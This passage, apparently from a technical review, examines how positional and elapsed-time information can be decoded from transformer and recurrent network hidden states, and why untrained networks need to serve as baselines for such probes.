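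Wang and Chen suggest that encoders learn a less orderly table because a model that sees the words on both sides of a gap can fill it from the nearest few, and has little use for exact positions. Newer work supports the idea that the table depends on what else the model has to use it for. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained two small encoders with learned embeddings for 512 positions. One added them to the token vectors as usual. The other kept position in a separate stream of 48 entries, predicted words only from the remaining entries, and received the distances between tokens as an extra signal.

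In the ordinary encoder, the top two principal components of the table explained 23.4% of its variance. The expected figure for a random table of this size is about 1.3%, so training had added some structure. But these components were mainly rapid waves, which make a poor time axis because they repeat many times over the sequence. In the encoder with separate streams, the top two components were slow waves and explained 94.1% of the variance. The two encoders differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

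The embedding table says nothing direct about the deeper layers. To study those, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden state into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. Subtracting μ from the average at position t across texts gives pos(t), and subtracting it from the average over text c gives ctx(c). The last term is the remainder. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split into a positional vector that all inputs share and a semantic vector that differs between them.

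In GPT-2, the positional part, pos(t), traces a smooth spiral in only a few dimensions. To measure its size, Song and Zhong compared the strongest direction of variation in pos(t) with the strongest in the full hidden states. On ordinary web text the ratio was 1.00 at layer 0, so position dominates GPT-2's hidden states before any layer has processed them. The ratio was still 0.97 at layer 8, then fell to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the last layer.

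However, the layers also change the input embedding. When Song and Zhong fed GPT-2 random tokens, the hidden states at layer 1 were about 11 times longer than those at layer 0 and pointed in directions almost unrelated to them. The smooth shape survives, but the direction a probe uses to find position at layer 0 may not work at layer 1, so each layer needs its own probe.

Smoothness also depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on written addition problems and found that the positional part was jagged. Slow waves accounted for about half of its structure, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. A trained model can therefore have a strong positional signal that predicts held-out positions poorly.

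A temporal probe usually scores higher on pos(t) than on single hidden states, because pos(t) is an average over thousands of texts and averaging removes most of the token noise. The score on pos(t) therefore describes that average rather than the single hidden states available to the network.

### RoPE and NoPE

Most open language models now use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which despite its name adds no embedding to the hidden state. It acts inside attention, where it rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n as

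(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k

where R(m) rotates the i-th pair of entries by m · base^(−2i/d), with d now the width of the query. With a base of 10,000 the rotation speeds follow the same formula as the sinusoidal waves. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. A transformer with no explicit position signal, known as NoPE, leaves the rotations out as well.

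In both cases the hidden state at layer 0 is the token's vector, so a probe should score at the floor, which is slightly above zero on real text because some tokens tend to occur early or late. A marker that always opens the text identifies the first position, which gives an R² of 3/(n + 1) in sequences of n tokens. This is negligible for 1,000 tokens but 0.14 for 20. Dropping the marker and using random tokens should bring the score to zero. If it doesn't, the probing procedure has a leak.

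Song and Zhong's measurements fit this. In Llama 2, which uses RoPE, the positional part had a relative size of 0.04 at layer 0 on web text and was spread over many directions, as expected if it were left over from averaging a finite number of texts. At the next layer they reported, it was 0.15 and lay almost entirely along one direction. In BLOOM, which instead lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, the relative size rose from 0.01 to 0.14.

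Any decoding accuracy above the floor in deeper layers must have come through attention. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) traced this across the layers of language models with 1.3 billion parameters, using texts of 1,024 tokens. In the model without positional encodings (NoPE), a small neural probe did no better than a random baseline in the first layer. Within four layers it could estimate position, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on a model with learned positional embeddings. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the absolute position information in the attention patterns of RoPE models to the causal mask and the influence of the first token.

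Whether a model uses RoPE or NoPE still affects what a probe finds in later layers. Several recent models, including Command R7B and SmolLM3, use RoPE in some layers and NoPE in others. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compares small models that differ only in their attention design, using prompts that list 20 items. When every layer used RoPE, a linear probe on a middle layer identified an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy (chance is 5%). Accuracy fell to 82.7% when only the layers limited to the nearest 128 tokens used RoPE, and most of the drop came from removing RoPE in the other layers rather than from the short window. The test prompts were new but used the same 20 places, so the results show that the models distinguish the places, but not whether the places lie along an ordered axis.

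## The untrained transformer baseline

A causal transformer with random weights produces a positional signal above layer 0, because the causal mask makes each token average over a different number of earlier tokens. RoPE and NoPE models also have a positional signal above layer 0, and part of it may come from training.

### How averaging encodes position

Chi and colleagues derived the effect for the first layer of a GPT-style model with no positional embeddings. Their example model has 12 attention heads, hidden states of width d = 768, and random weights, all with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.02. The inputs are distinct random vectors whose entries have the same mean and standard deviation as the weights.

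The layer first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so they have a variance of 1. Each entry of a query, key or value is then a weighted sum of d normalised entries. With weights of variance σ², the sum has a variance of dσ², which is 0.31 here.

After division by the square root of the head's width, the attention scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.31 (again dσ²). Scores this close to zero make attention fairly even, so each of the m tokens visible from position m gets a weight of roughly 1/m, give or take 30%. Chi and colleagues state a smaller spread because their formula for the variance of the scores divides by the number of heads one extra time. Correcting this makes little difference, since unevenness of this size raises the variance of the weighted average by only about a tenth.

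The attention output at position m is therefore close to a plain average of m independent value vectors, multiplied by the output matrix. Averaging m independent numbers divides their variance by m, and the output matrix multiplies it by another dσ²:

variance at position m ≈ (dσ² / m) · dσ² = d²σ⁴ / m

This comes to 0.094 at the first position, 0.00094 at the hundredth and 0.00018 at the 512th. The size of the vector indicates the position, although neither the input nor the weights encode position.

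The effect depends on the causal mask. Without it, every token averages over the whole sequence, so the variance is the same everywhere. More generally, reordering the input of an unmasked network with no positional signal only reorders its hidden states, so no probe could find position in them. Haviv and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained a RoBERTa-style masked language model, which has no causal mask, without positional information. Like a similar model trained by Luo and colleagues, it barely learned its task, with a perplexity of 147.

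The effect also depends on the inputs being different. Yin, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *StableMask* that attention weights sum to one, so the average of m copies of a vector is the same vector for any m. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves for a wide class of networks that the mask, the total length and position-dependent attention scores are not enough by themselves to reveal position. This suggests a simple check. On a text of one repeated token, the probe's performance should fall to the floor for any RoPE or NoPE model, trained or not. If it doesn't, position information is entering by some other route.

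### What the residual connection and normalisation leave

The residual connection adds the input back to the attention output, so the variance becomes

σ² + d²σ⁴ / m

With the numbers above, the attention part is the larger of the two up to about position 236. The total falls from 0.095 at the first position to 0.0006 at the 512th, so the signal remains clear after the addition, partly because the input vectors are small. If their entries had a variance of 1, the attention output would add less than 0.1% to that variance at position 100.

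The next layer normalisation is a greater threat, because it divides each vector by its own size and size is where the signal was. Chi and colleagues show that some of it survives in the way the variance is spread over the entries. For a given set of random weights, the variance of entry j after normalisation is

(mσ² + cⱼ) / (mσ² + d²σ⁴)

where cⱼ is the sum of squares of row j of the output matrix times the value matrix. On average cⱼ equals d²σ⁴, in which case the fraction is 1 at every position. But individual rows deviate from the average by about 7%. An entry with a large cⱼ has a variance slightly above 1 early in the sequence that drifts down to 1, and an entry with a small cⱼ does the reverse.

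Those differences are slight, but directions that combine many entries differ more, because a product of random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. Even a probe that used all of these differences could estimate position only to within about 15% at position 100 and 22% at position 512 (a calculation for the first layer, not a published measurement).

Where the researcher takes the hidden state therefore matters, because the difference in size is present in the residual stream but not in the normalised copy that the next layer receives. Some researchers scale every hidden state to unit length before fitting a probe, which removes the clearest positional signal in an untrained network.

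### How well a probe can do

To test whether a probe could find the signal, Chi and colleagues froze a 12-layer model with random weights and fed it random vectors instead of text, so that the probe could not learn which words tend to come early. They trained the probe, a two-layer ReLU classifier, to predict each token's position in 512-token sequences and averaged the results over five random seeds. The mean error was below 128 positions, the lowest error achievable by guessing, and fell as the number of layers increased.

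They attribute the poorer results at low layers to the tiny variances there, which make the probe hard to train. They give a similar reason for the larger errors late in the sequence, where the variance has almost stopped changing. Optimisation may well play a part, but there is also a statistical limit that training cannot remove.

Suppose a probe could recover 768 independent coordinates from the attention output. An estimate of variance from n independent numbers has a relative error of √(2/n), which is 5.1% for n = 768. As the variance is proportional to 1/m, the estimate of position has the same relative error:

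| Position | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 positions |
| 100 | 5 positions |
| 512 | 26 positions |

These figures are also calculations, and they are optimistic. Random weights make the output coordinates partly dependent on each other, so a probe that used only the length of the vector would have an error closer to 9%. Still, an error of 5% would give a mean absolute error of about 10 positions over the whole sequence and an R² of 0.99. A probe on a trained model can therefore reach a high R² even if the model has learned nothing about position.

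The error from averaging in the first layer grows with m, which helps test whether averaging could explain a probe's accuracy. Averaging can explain the result if the probe is accurate to a position or two near the start and steadily loses precision afterwards. If the probe is still accurate to a few positions at position 5,000, something else must be involved, since the same calculation gives an error of about 250 there.

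### Linear probes and the first token

A linear probe cannot detect changes in variance alone. If the distribution of each entry is symmetric around zero at every position, any weighted sum of the entries averages zero at every position, however much its variance changes.

In a network made only of attention, normalisation and residual connections, with no constant offsets, the best linear probe for elapsed time has an R² of 0 at any depth if each input is as likely as its negation. Negating all the input vectors also negates the queries and keys, so the attention scores and weights stay the same and every hidden state is negated. The hidden states at each position therefore average to zero, and the best linear probe predicts the mean elapsed time for every input. A ReLU probe on the same vectors could still do very well.

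Real networks break the symmetry in several ways, each of which gives a linear probe something to use. The simplest is a fixed first token, such as the marker that many models place at the start of every text. Its value vector enters the average at position m with a weight of 1/m:

attention output ≈ W · (first token) / m + W · (sum of the other tokens) / m

Here W applies the value matrix and then the output matrix. The first term points in the same direction in every text, so it does not average out. A linear probe can measure how far the hidden state extends in that direction.

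The marker's trace in the average fades as 1/m, with most of the change in the first few tokens. Over 512 positions, a straight line fitted to a noiseless 1/m therefore recovers position with an R² of only 0.09. Normalisation divides the average by its size, which shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so the trace also falls roughly as 1/√m. A line fits this slower decay better, and the R² can reach 0.36. Feeding the network the marker followed by one repeated token isolates the trace, since the rest of the average no longer varies.

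Depth makes the first token more prominent. With even attention and no residual connections, its share of the hidden state at position 100 is 1% after one layer. In the second layer, token 100 averages over tokens that each contain some of the first token already, and the share rises to (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100)/100, or 5.2%. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) gives the general rule for long sequences. After H such layers, the influence on the final token of a token a fraction x of the way through the text is

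(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For two or more layers, this grows without limit as x approaches 0. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that without residual connections, every token's context converges on the first token as layers are added. In that limit, all the hidden states would be the same and no longer reveal position. Residual connections prevent this by preserving each token's own vector. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* that causal attention alone favours early tokens, but stacking it with layer normalisation favours recent ones.

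The MLPs provide another linear signal. Their activation functions have a positive average output, which also lets untrained networks encode sentence length, so a random MLP adds roughly the same vector at every position. The attention output shrinks as m grows, but this vector does not. The next normalisation divides by the total size, which makes the vector slightly larger at later positions.

Ordinary text adds a third cue to position, because some words are far more common than others and their vectors do not cancel out. The running average therefore settles on a fixed vector. If two tokens picked at random match 1% of the time, this vector is as large as the random part of the average by about position 100. This slows the fall in variance described by Chi and colleagues, who list repeated tokens as a limit of their analysis. But it also gives a linear probe a fixed direction in which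 normalised states move as the text goes on.

A low linear score for an untrained copy therefore doesn't establish that position is absent from its hidden states. If training raises the linear score from 0.2 to 0.9 while a ReLU probe scores 0.95 on both networks, training has made existing information easier to read rather than taught the network to track position. Distinguishing these cases requires fitting both probes to both networks. An alternative to the ReLU probe that needs less compute is a linear probe with one extra input, the reciprocal of the mean square of the hidden state's entries. For the attention output, this reciprocal is proportional to m.

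### Similarity between neighbouring tokens

Averaging also makes the vectors at neighboring positions similar. The averages at positions 20 and 21 have 20 tokens in common, so they are nearly the same, while the average at position 5 shares only 5 tokens with either. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured this effect with an adjacency score. For each token, they took every pair of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar hidden state. Random vectors score about 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

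The networks had six layers and no positional signal, and the tasks were short puzzles with digits, such as adding two numbers or writing a number backwards. Before training, the token vectors scored between 0.47 and 0.49. One layer of attention raised the score to between 0.97 and 0.99, and the later layers scored 0.99 or 1.00. The table shows how the score on the reversal task, with inputs of up to 22 tokens, depends on the weights.

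| Weights | Token vectors | After layer 1 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, σ = 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random, σ = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Random, mean 8 instead of 0 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Trained | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Large weights destroy the pattern because they make the attention uneven. Multiplying σ by 10 multiplies the spread of the scores by 100, and each token then attends almost entirely to one or two others. Neighbouring tokens have different queries, so they attend to different tokens and their outputs no longer overlap. Chi and colleagues found that the variance still fell with position at σ = 0.2, so the size signal persists at larger weights than the similarity signal does. Zuo and colleagues also found no adjacency pattern in networks without a causal mask, even though those networks had learned positional embeddings.

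The two studies agree up to this point but seem to disagree about what a probe can recover. Zuo and colleagues trained a four-layer neural probe to predict position in sequences of 32 digits, using only the digits 5 to 9 for training and only 0 to 4 for testing. The probe received either the hidden state, the variance of its entries, or its similarity to the hidden state at the last position. In untrained networks, the raw hidden states gave the worst results and the similarities the best. Zuo and colleagues conclude that untrained networks contain no fixed information about absolute position, whereas Chi and colleagues had found that a probe could recover position from them.

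Chi and colleagues trained and tested their probe on random vectors of the same kind, which pointed in every direction. But in the digit experiment, the first-layer averages are mixtures of five token vectors in training and of five others in testing. Random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the test hidden states lay in directions where the training data had hardly any variation. The probe could have learned how hidden states shrink along the training directions and still have failed on the test digits. Variance and similarity are single numbers that mean the same thing in any direction, so they carry over to new digits.

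The digits also weaken the size signal. Two random digits from a set of five match a fifth of the time, so the variance of the average levels off at a fifth of its starting value. It falls to 28% of that value by position 10, but only to 22.5% by position 32. This may partly explain why variance did worse than similarity.

The similarity feature uses two hidden states, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary temporal probe that reads only one. For independent tokens, the similarity between the averages at positions m and 32 is about √(m/32). Because the length was always 32, this similarity nearly determines m. The experiment shows that the hidden states of an untrained network jointly contain the order of the tokens. This is consistent with the result of Chi and colleagues, which shows that each state alone also contains information about position.

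The untrained network should be tested the same way as the trained one. Probes are usually tested on new texts with familiar words, and on that test the untrained copy will probably score above the floor. Holding out part of the vocabulary makes the test harder for both networks. If the trained network passes this harder test and its untrained copy fails, the trained network has learned to represent position in a form that does not depend on the words.

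### Rotary embeddings, width and attention windows

Chowdhury shows that RoPE, which most current models use, does not disturb the averaging before training. Random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, and rotating them doesn't change that, so attention still spreads evenly on average, at about 1/m per token. In an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, Chowdhury measured how strongly each input position influenced the last hidden state. The profiles with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99. Chowdhury measured influence and did not train a probe, but the result supports applying Chi and colleagues' argument to random copies of RoPE models, including the random Llama control in the later worked case.

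Width affects the baseline more than RoPE does. The spread of the attention scores is dσ², where d is the width, so a σ of 0.02 gives 0.31 at a width of 768 and 1.64 at 4,096. At the larger width, a few tokens dominate each average, and the output varies as much as an average over a fifteenth of the available tokens. The variance still falls roughly as 1/m over long stretches, but neighbouring tokens overlap less. Results from a small random model may therefore not carry over to a large one, so the baseline needs a full-size copy.

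Length has its own effect on the similarity signal. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) give the expected similarity between two even averages, k tokens apart, as approximately

√((m − k) / m)

The similarity between a state and the one 10 tokens earlier is 0.82 at position 30 and 0.995 at position 1,000, where it is almost as high as the similarity to the nearest neighbour. Dawes and colleagues confirmed the trend in untrained networks with sequences of 8,192 tokens and noted that Zuo and colleagues had tested sequences of only about 30 tokens.

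Many recent models limit some of their layers to a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens. Past position w, every average in such a layer covers the same number of tokens, so its variance stops falling. The similarity between two tokens k apart is about 1 − k/w anywhere in the text and reaches zero when their windows stop overlapping. A sliding-window layer therefore carries information about the distance between tokens throughout the text but little about their absolute position, although stacking layers extends its reach. This fits earlier work that Dawes and colleagues cite, in which probes recovered absolute position from trained NoPE models with full attention but not from models that alternated full attention with sliding windows. An untrained copy with the wrong window pattern would give the wrong baseline.

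### The same signals after training

In 2022, Haviv and colleagues found, surprisingly, that language models can work without positional encodings. On a large text collection, their model without these encodings (NoPE) reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned positional embeddings. They suggested that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before each position. Their position probe was more accurate at the start of a sequence than later on, as the averaging account predicts.

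Haviv and colleagues probed only trained networks and described the positional information as something the models learn. Chi and colleagues showed the following year that some of it needs no learning, so it is unknown how much training added in the earlier models. Haviv and colleagues also found that shuffling the tokens before a word raised the loss on that word from about 4 to about 11, and took this as evidence that the model uses its positional information. The result is evidence that the model uses word order, but it cannot show whether the model uses a count of the preceding tokens, because shuffling them leaves their number unchanged.

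The effects of random initialisation fade unevenly during training. In a NoPE model that Chi and colleagues trained on web text, the lowest layer still had near-even attention and a variance that fell with position much as the formula predicts, while the higher layers departed from both patterns. Zuo and colleagues applied their adjacency score to the variances. In the last layer, the score dropped from 0.97 or more before training to between 0.43 and 0.85 afterwards. In sliding-window models, by contrast, training strengthened the initial similarity between neighbours.

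Wu and colleagues tested whether a network can use the causal mask's positional signal. They trained two-layer attention networks to retrieve a label from a short list, with the answer always in either the first or the last position. Networks with sinusoidal embeddings or RoPE learned to favour both ends. Networks with only the causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. Wu and colleagues infer that the mask merely biases networks towards early tokens and does not imitate a positional encoding. The result also fits a positional signal that is precise at the start of the list and becomes less precise towards the end.

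The most detailed evidence for trained RoPE models comes from Ruscio and colleagues, who studied attention scores instead of probing hidden states. RoPE should make these scores depend only on the distance between tokens, so the researchers first fitted each head's scores with a separate value for every distance, then added the two tokens' absolute positions to the fit. They called the resulting increase in R² "leakage". It averaged 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, but was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five positions and small after the first 25.

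Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask without retraining. The leakage fell to 35% of its former value in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. They attribute the part that disappeared to the mask and the part that remained to position-dependent content in the residual stream. This assumes that the two parts add up, which they call approximate because removing the mask changes the hidden states throughout the network. They explain the mask's part by the number of terms in the sum that normalises the attention weights, but their measure uses the scores before that normalisation. The mask does not affect those scores within a layer and can change them only through hidden states from earlier layers, so both parts probably reach the scores through the residual stream.

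The first token can attend only to itself, so when every text opens with the same marker, the marker's hidden state at each layer is the same in every text. In Llama and Mistral, this state has a norm about 14 times that of a typical one, and many heads attend to it heavily. With the mask removed in Llama, replacing the marker's embedding cut the remaining leakage at the first five positions by 40%.

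Heavy attention to the first token also changes the trace that a linear probe could use. If the first token's score exceeds the others by s, its weight at position m is

eˢ / (eˢ + m − 1)

This weight stays near 1 until m approaches eˢ, then falls. With s = 0 it is 1/m, as in an untrained network, while with s = 6 it drops to a half at around position 400. Training could make the first-token trace informative far into a text by raising s in some heads, even if those heads serve a purpose unrelated to position.

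In Llama, the average leakage was 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens, so the content of the text is not its source. It is still unclear how much of the leakage comes from training, because the random-token test kept the learned weights and Ruscio and colleagues did not measure leakage in untrained copies.

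## The untrained recurrent network baseline

The hidden states of an untrained recurrent network can contain information about elapsed time, because each event leaves a trace that changes in the same way every time the event occurs. With typical random weights, the trace may be gone after a few dozen steps, whereas the positional signal in an untrained transformer loses precision gradually over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

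### How a fading trace encodes time

Consider a linear network, which is the Elman network without the tanh function and the constant offset. At step 0, a brief input such as a tone adds a vector w to a hidden state of zero. If no more input arrives, the network just multiplies its state by the weight matrix W at every step:

h(t) = Wᵗ w

After the tone ends, the hidden state keeps changing and follows the same path every time. A probe fitted to that path can decode the elapsed time t from a single state.

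How long this lasts depends on the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along particular directions. Suppose the trace shrinks by a factor λ at every step, and each hidden state contains noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the initial trace. The trace sinks to the level of the noise after

ln(100) / −ln(λ)

steps. This is about 44 steps for a factor of 0.9 and 458 for 0.99 (calculations, not published measurements).

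The slower trace lasts longer, but it is less precise at first because neighbouring steps differ by less. The typical error is the noise divided by the change per step:

| Steps since the event | Error with λ = 0.9 | Error with λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 steps | 1.1 steps |
| 40 | 6 steps | 1.5 steps |
| 200 | trace lost | 7 steps |
| 400 | trace lost | 55 steps |

A random recurrent matrix has many eigenvalues, so the network's hidden states combine fast-decaying traces, which can be used to date recent events precisely, with slower ones that last longer. Adding units helps only to a limited extent. If 100 units carry the same trace with independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise tenfold, but a trace that decays by a factor of 0.9 per step remains usable for only about 22 more steps.

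Some eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which rotate the state as well as shrinking it, so different units peak at different times. An extreme case is a matrix that passes each unit's activity to the next unit in a chain. A single pulse then activates one unit after another, like time cells, which are neurons that fire at particular moments within an interval. Stacking layers has a similar effect. If every layer has a decay factor of 0.9 and passes its activity to the next, the response to a pulse peaks immediately in the first layer and after about 9, 18 and 27 steps in the next three.

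Many recurrent networks use gates to control what they keep. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each unit has a memory cell with the value c:

c(t+1) = f · c(t) + i · g

Here g is the new content, and the input gate i and the forget gate f are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how fast the trace decays. With small random weights and no offset, f stays close to 0.5, and the trace falls to the 1% level after about 7 steps. Some software starts the forget gate with an offset of 1, which raises f to 0.73 and lengthens this decay to 15 steps.

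Most simulated networks have no noise. If trials differ only in elapsed time, only rounding limits how precisely a probe can decode that time. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a memory cell that settles just below 1 stops changing after about 24 steps with a forget gate of 0.5 and about 53 steps with 0.73. A probe with no penalty on large weights could in principle identify every step up to that point, using differences far too small to detect in a brain or in a network with varied inputs. Adding a little noise to the hidden states of both the trained and the untrained network removes this artificial precision.

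### Resetting the state starts a clock

Researchers usually reset the hidden state to zero at the start of each sequence or trial, and the reset acts like a stimulus. Suppose the linear network also adds a constant offset b at every step. It then has a resting state h*, at which another step changes nothing, so that h* = Wh* + b. Starting from zero, the state at step t is

h(t) = h* − Wᵗ h*

The second term has the same form as the trace of a tone, with −h* in place of w. The network relaxes from zero to its resting state in the same way on every trial, so a probe can decode elapsed time during this relaxation even without a stimulus.

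If the offset is zero and there is no input, the resting state is also zero and the hidden state does not change. Whether elapsed time can be decoded from a network without input can therefore depend on whether the software initializes the offsets to zero. A constant input, or a varied input with a non-zero average, has the same effect as an offset.

Varied inputs also make the variance of the hidden state depend on elapsed time, a signal that only a nonlinear probe can use. Just after a reset, the state contains only a few inputs. Each step adds another while the older ones fade, so the variance climbs from zero and levels off. With a decay factor of 0.9, it comes within 1% of its final value after 22 steps. In an untrained transformer, the variance falls with position instead.

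Both signals exist only near the start of the sequence. For a single noiseless unit with a decay factor of 0.9, the R² of a linear probe drops from 0.46 over 100 steps to 0.06 over 1,000. A probe can therefore score near zero on long sequences even when the hidden state encodes elapsed time precisely for the first twenty steps, which is another reason to plot error against position.

One can measure how much of a score comes from the reset by feeding the network unrelated input for a few hundred steps before the sequence begins. If the network has fading memory, meaning that it gradually loses traces of earlier inputs and its starting state, the effect of the reset will be gone by then.

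### Weight scale and reservoir computing

The size of the random weights largely determines how high the baseline is. The usual measure of that size is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of W. For a network of N units whose weights are independent with standard deviation σ, the spectral radius is about σ√N.

One common software default draws the recurrent weights uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N. This gives a spectral radius of about 0.58 at any network size, so the trace of an event falls to the 1% level after about 8 steps. Another common default uses a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of vectors. The trace would then never fade in a linear network, but tanh shrinks it slowly, roughly as 1/√t. Two untrained copies of the same architecture can therefore give very different baselines, depending on which software created them.

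Larger weights can make a network chaotic. *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks* starts from a network with a gain of 1.6, which is equivalent to the spectral radius here, and describes its activity before training as self-perpetuating and chaotic. In such a network, small differences between two runs grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. Time is easy to decode when every trial has the same input and no noise, because the hidden states follow exactly the same path, but when the inputs vary, a probe fitted to some trials can fail on the rest.

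This complicates the use of randomised copies that match a trained network's weight sizes. In a network of 128 units, independent weights with a standard deviation of 0.14 give a spectral radius of about 1.6. Training can arrange weights of this size into a stable network, but permuting or redrawing them destroys that arrangement and may leave a chaotic copy, whose poor score would exaggerate the benefit of training. It is worth reporting each copy's spectral radius with its score.

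Engineers have long used untrained recurrent networks in reservoir computing, where they leave the recurrent weights random and train only a readout, usually a linear one. *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) credits the idea to Herbert Jaeger and Wolfgang Maass, who developed it independently. A temporal probe on an untrained recurrent network is in effect a reservoir computer trained to output elapsed time.

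*Echo State Transformer* (2025) gives the update rule for Jaeger's version, the echo state network:

s(t) = (1 − α) · s(t−1) + α · f(W_in·u(t) + W·s(t−1))

Here, s is the hidden state, W_in holds the input weights, f is usually tanh, and the leak rate α controls how quickly the state changes. In the linear case, an eigenvalue ρ of W produces a decay factor of 1 − α(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, so the trace lasts 458 steps instead of 44, even though the weight matrix is the same.

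An echo state network must eventually lose all information about its starting state, as *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) explains, and this implies fading memory. The usual measure of how much it retains is its memory capacity:

MC = Σₖ corr²(u(t−k), yₖ(t))

where yₖ is a linear readout trained to reproduce the input from k steps earlier. A capacity of 20 could mean perfect recall of 20 past inputs or recall of half the variance in 40. Jaeger showed that with independent random inputs the capacity cannot exceed N, the number of units. According to *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025), it often levels off at or below that limit in practice. *Edge of Stability Echo State Network* (2023) reports reaching the maximum by mixing an ordinary reservoir with a linear one that uses an orthogonal matrix.

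Jaeger's bound limits how many past inputs a linear probe can recall when the inputs are independent, but it does not limit how long a network can time a single event. For example, if a tone sounds independently at random on each step, a linear probe on 128 units can perfectly decode whether a tone sounded k steps ago for at most 128 values of k. After a single event, a nonlinear probe can decode the elapsed time indefinitely from one decaying unit without noise.

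### Fixed points, random trajectories and ramps

A recurrent network's hidden states do not always encode elapsed time. Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020), in *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, compared three kinds of dynamics with recordings from monkeys that had to remember something or judge an interval during a delay.

In one kind of network dynamics, the state settles at a fixed point, with a different point for each remembered item. Once it has settled, only noise distinguishes one moment from another. In a second kind, the state of a randomly connected network keeps moving in new directions through state space. In a third, the state follows a low-dimensional path, along which the activity of many units steadily rises or falls.

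Cueva and colleagues used two measurements to tell them apart. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two moments in each pair and tested it on new trials. They also calculated the cumulative dimensionality, the number of dimensions the path has covered up to a given moment.

| Dynamics | Can time be decoded? | Cumulative dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | Only during the initial transient | Rises, then levels off |
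| Stabilised random network | Throughout | Keeps rising |
| Low-dimensional paths | Throughout, within the limits of noise | Rises, then levels off |

The random network in this comparison initially had chaotic trajectories. Cueva and colleagues used a published method to stabilise them so that they would repeat from trial to trial, which means the network is not quite an untrained baseline. Without stabilisation, noise would have made time much harder to decode.

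The monkeys' neural activity was low-dimensional in all four tasks. Its dimensionality grew quickly for about half a second, then slowly or not at all. Time was easiest to decode in the two tasks that required the monkeys to measure an interval. When they only had to compare two vibrations separated by 3 or 6 seconds, a classifier could distinguish moments only if they were at least roughly half a second apart. The number of recorded neurons does not explain this difference, since one of the two interval tasks had only 48, compared with 160 and 139 for the vibration task.

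Cueva and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each neuron's average activity and subtracted it from every trial. Decoding accuracy then fell almost to chance in the monkeys and in recurrent networks trained on the same tasks, but remained high in the stabilised random network. This subtraction is easy to add to any temporal probe of a recurrent network. If decoding is still accurate afterwards, the probe must be using something other than steady ramps, such as the curved relaxation that follows a reset.

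The trained networks also show that training can remove information about time. The network for the vibration task matched the monkeys' activity only if it was also trained to predict when the second vibration would arrive. Without that training, it stored the first vibration at a fixed point, and time could no longer be decoded after the initial transient. Decoding could be more accurate from an untrained network whose state is still changing, so a trained network can score below the baseline.

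Dimensionality also affects whether a readout generalises to later times. Cueva and colleagues point out that monkeys can cope with a longer delay without retraining. On a low-dimensional path, a readout learned at one moment still works at later ones. If the path takes a new direction at every moment, the earlier states contain no information about the later ones. A probe trained on such a path will fail on held-out time points, as it does on a random table of positional embeddings. Holding out whole blocks of time therefore helps to distinguish a ramp from a random trajectory.

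### Time cells in untrained agents

In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) looked for time cells and ramping cells in simulated agents. Each agent used a recurrent layer of 128 LSTM units to compute its next action and estimate value (the reward it could expect, with later rewards counting for less). For each task, they trained 50 agents, each starting from different random weights.

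In one of the two main tasks, the agent had to say which of two stimuli lasted longer. Each stimulus lasted 10 to 40 steps, with a 20-step delay between them. In the other, the agent received one of two stimuli, waited 40 steps and then had to choose the one it had not received. This second task requires memory but no timing. After training, Lin and colleagues froze the weights and recorded 5,000 episodes.

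Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the timing task. A linear regression decoder also recovered elapsed time accurately, even during the delay between the two stimuli, when there was nothing to time.

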